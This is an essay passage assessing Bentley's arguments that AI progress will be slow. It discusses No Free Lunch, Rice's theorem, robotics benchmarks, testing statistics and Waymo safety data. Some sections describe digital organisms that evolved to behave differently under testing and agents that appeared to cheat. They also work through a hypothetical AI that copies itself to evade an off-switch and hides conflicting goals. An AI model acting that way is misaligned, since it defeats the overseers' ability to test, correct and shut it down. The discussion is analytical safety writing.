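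In one case, Charles Ofria studied digital organisms that copy themselves inside a computer. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed any that were faster than their parents. After a while the organisms sped up anyway. They had evolved to stop copying themselves in response to the test environment's inputs, but they still copied themselves outside it. When Ofria made the test inputs look like the normal ones, some organisms evolved to use their speed-up only part of the time, so a fraction of them passed the test.

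These programs had no malice and no idea that researchers existed, so a program can produce an unwanted result without intending to. The anecdotes provide little evidence about danger to humanity, because the programs were tiny, the damage stayed inside simulations, and the researchers usually found and corrected the fault. The collection also can't show how often such things happen, because colleagues sent in their most surprising stories.

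Larger systems can go wrong in the same way. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology discusses a Google project in which AI agents built an operating system from scratch. In an earlier run the agents appeared to cheat, so the team added safeguards and ran the task again. In Scientific American's *Don't Panic about AI*, Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, compares the general problem to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, got exactly that and regretted it. Russell thought general-purpose intelligence was several breakthroughs away, so he was not predicting imminent disaster.

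### Why a harmless goal could still be dangerous

Häggström's chapter explains why an AI's badly chosen goal might endanger everyone, even though Midas's wish ruined only his own household. It uses a theory that Häggström names after the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. The theory holds that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, and that almost any final goal gives it reason to pursue certain other goals as a means to it, called instrumental goals. Häggström lists survival, acquiring hardware and other resources, improving itself and keeping its final goal unchanged. He adds that an AI whose final goal conflicts with human values also has reason to hide this until it can overcome resistance.

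He illustrates this with Bostrom's paperclip factory, in which an AI told to make as many clips as possible becomes superintelligent and turns the whole planet, including people, into clips. Häggström says the story is deliberately a caricature. A smaller example with numbers shows how survival is relevant.

Suppose an AI runs a factory that makes a million clips a year, and its only goal is to make as many as possible in ten years. Production stops if the engineers switch the AI off, and the AI estimates a 50% chance that they will do so after the first year. If it does nothing, it can expect 0.5 × 1 million + 0.5 × 10 million = 5.5 million clips. It could instead copy itself to an outside computer and run the factory from there, which would reduce production by 100,000 clips. It can then expect 9.9 million clips, so it makes the copy. It does this without a built-in survival instinct or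 any hostility towards the engineers, and the calculation would be the same if the factory made vaccines.

The engineers could change the goal by subtracting 5 million clips from the AI's score for evading the switch. Copying itself would then be worth only 4.9 million, so it would leave the switch alone. But the penalty has to cover every way of evading the switch, including those the engineers haven't thought of, and Feldt's brakes and Ofria's organisms exploited loopholes their designers had missed. In Brussels, Steven Pinker's solution was "don't build such stupid systems!" Häggström would like that too, but he thinks it is extremely difficult.

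The argument applies only to an AI that aims at long-term results, understands that people might switch it off, can stop them and has no overriding reason not to. A number-plate reader meets none of these conditions. Häggström himself says the theory is not established in the way a mathematical theorem is and may need revision.

Four days after the collection appeared, Häggström attacked Bentley's essay on his blog, calling it "abysmally bad" and listing seven objections. One concerned instrumental goals, the theory that an AI could harm people because they are in its way, even without wanting to hurt them. Häggström said Bentley knew the theory, because he had cited Häggström's book and heard him explain it in Brussels, yet simply declared that there was no evidence of a wish to harm us. Häggström called this "deeply dishonest". The charge is too strong, since Bentley does give a reason,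 the comparison with domesticated species. But Häggström is right that Bentley never explains what is wrong with the theory and instead asks whether an AI would want to hurt people.

Some sceptics argue that AI will probably fail in smaller ways before it fails in ways that could cause extinction, and that people will learn from these warnings. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) discuss this argument in *AI Risk Skepticism* and reply that nobody knows how fast AI will advance or how a future system might fail. People also have to notice small failures to learn from them, and tests can miss them, as they did with Ofria's organisms, which behaved perfectly whenever he tested them.

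## Do the needs for new designs and for testing hold AI back?

Bentley has two further reasons to expect slow progress. His second law of AI is that intelligence needs the right structure, so more computing power won't produce intelligence without new designs. His third law is that every new design needs exhaustive testing, which takes longer as AI becomes more capable. These needs would slow a self-improving AI as much as they slow its human makers.

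### A new structure for every problem

In his chapter of the collection by Bentley and colleagues, Bentley uses his second law to argue that the arrangement of neurons matters more than their number. He is replying to people who reason that if a human brain has a hundred billion neurons, an AI with a trillion simulated ones must be cleverer than a human. Seeing, moving muscles and storing memories each need a different arrangement, and some animals do astonishing things with very few neurons. For each new kind of problem, an AI's designers must invent a structure and add it without spoiling the existing ones. Researchers know little about which structures suit which problems, so they have to use trial and error.

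Nearly all of Bentley's colleagues would agree that size alone is not enough, since a trillion neurons connected at random would do nothing useful. His claim that every kind of problem needs its own structure is more controversial. He supports it with the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for search methods in 1997.

In the theorem, a problem *f* gives a score to every candidate solution. A search method *a* tries *m* different candidates and ends up with a list of scores, *d*. For any two methods, a₁ and a₂, and any list of scores,

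Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here P is the probability that the method gets that list on that problem, and Σ_f adds these probabilities over every possible problem. The two totals are always equal, so a method that beats another on some problems must lose to it on others, and the gains and losses cancel out.

For example, suppose an engineer has three designs, A, B and C, each of which either works or fails, and has time to test only two. Whichever two she picks, she finds a working design in six of the eight possible combinations of results. Now suppose the designs form a series, such as three thicknesses of table leg, and the result changes at most once along the series. This rules out the combination in which only B works and the one in which only B fails. In the remaining six, testing A and C finds a working design five times, while testing A and B finds one only four times.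 Testing A and C is now the better method because the remaining problems have something in common.

In real problems, similar designs usually have similar scores. Moving a table leg by a millimetre, for example, hardly affects whether the table stands up. The program that evolved tables in 1995 relied on this when it made small changes to its best designs. If the scores of similar tables had been unrelated, the program would have done no better than guessing.

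In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Micah Goldblum and colleagues made this argument about learning. They measured regularity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a given set of data. Almost all possible data have no regularity to exploit, and fewer than one in a thousand strings of ones and zeros can be shortened by more than ten digits. Real data, such as photographs, can often be compressed a great deal. The researchers found that neural networks designed for images could also compress data from unrelated fields, and that language models tend to produce simple sequences even before any training. A single method can therefore do well on many kinds of real problems, although it would do no better than any other when averaged over all conceivable problems.

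Bentley writes that we need a new algorithm for each problem if we want the *most effective* intelligence, and that qualified claim is often true. A program written only for chess can play better than a general-purpose model while using far less computing power. But a general AI would not have to be the best at everything, and it could write a chess program or use an existing one when it needed to.

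The theorem also covers whatever method the human brain uses, so if it ruled out general intelligence, it would rule out ours. Bentley answers that the brain combines countless specialised structures. *Flexible Brains + Structured Bodies*, a psychology paper, argues instead that brains are flexible and general, and that much of the specialised structure is in the body, where the eyes, ears and skin filter the world into patterns that a brain can learn from. Bentley himself mentions that some parts of the brain can partly take over the work of damaged ones, which would be surprising if each part were fit for only one kind of problem.

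### Can an AI check its own changes?

Bentley also cites Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. He takes it to mean that an AI that can modify itself could never know that a change works in every case without trying it out.

Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's results have a chosen property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The proof uses Alan Turing's earlier discovery that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose someone had a checker that could always tell whether a program correctly adds two numbers. To find out whether some other program stops, they could write a new program that first runs the other one and then adds two numbers. The new program adds correctly only if the other one stops, so the checker could be used to tell whether any program stops, which Turing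 had proved impossible.

This rules out a checker that works on all programs, but some individual programs can be proved correct. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large neural network or can write down exactly what a good answer to every question would be. Bentley is therefore right that AI developers depend on trials.

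However, developers don't need certainty to make progress. If a new version does better than the old one on a fair sample of problems, it is probably better, and they can keep it. Rice's theorem has always applied to human programmers, and software has improved anyway. Natural selection also produced the human brain without any proof that each change was an improvement.

### Six jobs for one machine

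In 2018 Bentley illustrated the second law with six tasks. He wrote that no existing AI could use one method to process speech, drive a car, learn a complex video game, control a robot running down a busy city street, wash dishes in a sink and plan a company's investments. He included deep learning, an already fashionable approach that trains neural networks with many layers.

He was right at the time, but general-purpose models can now do much of what he listed. They have held spoken conversations since 2024. They can also draft an investment strategy, although it may take years to find out whether the strategy was any good. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, presents a single system for using computers, writing software, and doing scientific and professional work.

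The closest test to Bentley's video game is ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract, turn-based environments that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels and invented its own shorthand for each environment's rules. The environments are simpler than most commercial games, but the model had to learn them as it played.

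Robots are harder. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The fifth attempt was remarkably good. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a more systematic test, in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details.

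The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It made no mistakes in playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting parts to a cart on a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. The models did much worse at dishwashing, which is on Bentley's list. Together they got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry into the washing machine.

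Specialised parts also do much of the physical work. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but did much better when they supervised a controller already trained for movement. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar division of labour. Its humanoid tidied a kitchen it had never seen, throwing away spoiled milk and collecting bags of coffee, while GPT Astra chose each action from a library of ready-made skills such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers. In another simulated contest, reported in 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four leading general models beat specialised robot software at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to it at handling objects, such as when opening doors or pouring.

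So Bentley has a point about hands and joints. But he overlooked that one general system could decide which specialised part to use, much as people use a calculator or hire an electrician.

### Better algorithms or bigger computers?

The more modest half of the second law, that resources alone are not enough, has strong support from inside the industry. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in models' abilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into a single scale and estimates that algorithms became about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's model in two years with one thirty-sixth of the computing power.

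Yet these improvements look different from the ones Bentley had in mind. The most important was the Transformer, a neural network design that replaced older ones for language in 2017 and 2018. It was a new structure, as the second law requires, but researchers then used it for images, speech and much else instead of inventing a new structure for each. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds that the Transformer's advantage over the older design grows as the models get bigger. A good structure can therefore make extra computing power more useful.

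Computing power also helps researchers find good structures, because they have to test their ideas. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume in their forecasts that spending on computing leads to better algorithms. Their model excludes an explosion driven by software alone. If they are right, a shortage of chips would also slow the search for new designs, which would fit Bentley's general expectation of gradual progress better than it fits his second law.

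### Ten colours and a hundred features

Bentley offers his third law in reply to people who expect AI to improve exponentially because computers have doubled in speed roughly every eighteen months. He argues that a second exponential slows this progress. Any small change to an intelligent system may destroy abilities it already had, he says, and nobody can predict mathematically what a new design will be able to do, so its makers must test each design on every variation of the problem it might meet.

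Bentley asks us to imagine an AI that sorts objects into two categories by colour alone and recognises ten colours, so there are ten possible kinds of object. If it also recognises ten shades, there are 10 × 10 = 100 kinds. With a hundred such features there are 10^100, far more than the atoms in the observable universe. He then asks us to suppose that the AI is driving our car and the categories are "road" and "obstacle".

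The multiplication is correct, but the argument would rule out AI that already exists. If exhaustive testing were necessary, each new feature would take ten times as much testing. Computers that double in speed every eighteen months need about five years to become ten times faster, so AI would gain one feature every five years. The police already use number-plate readers, Bentley's favourite example of real AI, which can't have been tested exhaustively. A small picture of a number plate might have 3,000 dots, and with ten levels of grey for each dot there are 10^3000 possible pictures. A few billion years were also not nearly long enough for evolution to test biological brains in every possible scenario, as Bentley writes that it did.

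Testers need far fewer cases if they choose them at random. If an AI fails in 0.1% of cases, its chance of passing all of 3,000 independent random tests is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. So if it passes them all, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. The calculation is the same whether there are a hundred possible cases or 10^100. Showing greater reliability takes more tests, but not exponentially more. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million tests.

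The result holds only for cases like the ones in the tests. Three thousand drives in the Arizona sun are very weak evidence of how a car will handle snow in Oslo. Random tests also offer poor protection against an attacker, who needs to find only one case that fails. And a system can behave differently under test, as Ofria's digital organisms did. Bentley is right to worry about unfamiliar cases, but checking every combination is not a practical way to deal with them.

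His claim about prediction also needs qualifying. During the first stage of training, developers measure how well a model predicts text. Kaplan writes that this measure, called loss, can forecast how strong the model will be afterwards. But loss is an overall measure, so developers still have to test whether the model gives safe advice about medicines, for example.

In a footnote, Bentley suggests that people are not clever enough to create intelligence, because they don't understand the brain or know why some of their best AI methods work. People do lack this knowledge, but developers have improved the methods without it.

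### How much testing does a driverless car need?

Bentley's main evidence for the third law was Google's driverless cars, which by June 2016 had covered 2,777,585 km (about 1.7 million miles) in autonomous mode. Google had been testing them for years and was still doing so when he wrote.

Even this distance was far too short to show that the cars were safe. The United States has roughly one road death for every 100 million miles driven. By the same reasoning as before, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does better than human drivers. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, which found that the cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. They concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars.

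The Google project, now called Waymo, has since driven 271 million miles (about 437 million km) without a driver, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). This is 157 times the distance Bentley quoted. *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reports that the fleet adds about 50 million miles every three months, so it now covers Bentley's distance roughly every three days. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026.

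Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. The company chose the comparison, but independent researchers have also found a large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a study of about 50 million miles in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin, Texas, was an exception. Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion, since human drivers would have caused only about three over 271 million miles.

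Driverless cars are the strongest evidence for the third law. They arrived late largely because of unusual situations on the road. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has a similar law, which says that unless developers carefully restrict where an AI operates, it will meet many rare cases that take decades to find and fix. Waymo restricted its cars to particular cities. But testing has become faster as the fleet has grown, whereas Bentley expected testing to become an ever greater obstacle. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, when its cars had driven only a little over 20 million miles. Most of the evidence for their safety comes from carrying passengers.

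### Will anyone wait for the tests?

Good evidence supports the third law's claim that a reliable AI needs a great deal of testing. Bentley also assumes that people will not use AI widely until it has had that testing. He quotes Marvin Minsky, who could not take stories of AI going wrong seriously because he found it hard to see why anyone would install such systems widely without many tests.

A company that tests its AI for another year may lose its customers to one that does not, and customers often accept an unreliable product if it is useful. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it warned that the chatbot sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, yet by one estimate 100 million people were using it two months later. Even with cars, the law does not always require an independent test. Fortune (2024) quotes Henry Liu, who wants a driving test for automated vehicles, as saying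 that Europe and China already had basic tests by third parties while the United States let companies certify themselves. The same article notes that owners who used Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" had to be ready to intervene at any time.

General-purpose models are harder to test than cars, because there is no equivalent of crashes per million miles. Developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and on adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. European law now requires both kinds of evaluation for the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks, as the computer scientist Alcides Fonseca explains. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes scores of 98% on a very difficult mathematics benchmark and 100% on one for exploiting software flaws. These scores measure what the model can do, and a high score for exploiting flaws does not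 suggest that it is safe.

Small tests can also give a false sense of reliability. GPT-6.2 Astra played the toy piano correctly in all ten of its scenes, but a system that fails 26% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Ten successes show that a robot can do the job, but not that it is reliable enough to work unsupervised.

Some developers want more outside scrutiny. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. They would check its safety practices and report incidents. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed going further. As Kaplan describes it, AI companies would adopt common limits, based partly on loss, and would not cross each one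 until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Testing would then hold AI back much as Bentley expected, but only because the companies had agreed to wait. Without an agreement or a law, the difficulty of testing is a reason to worry more about advanced AI, since companies can release a model long before anyone knows how it will behave.
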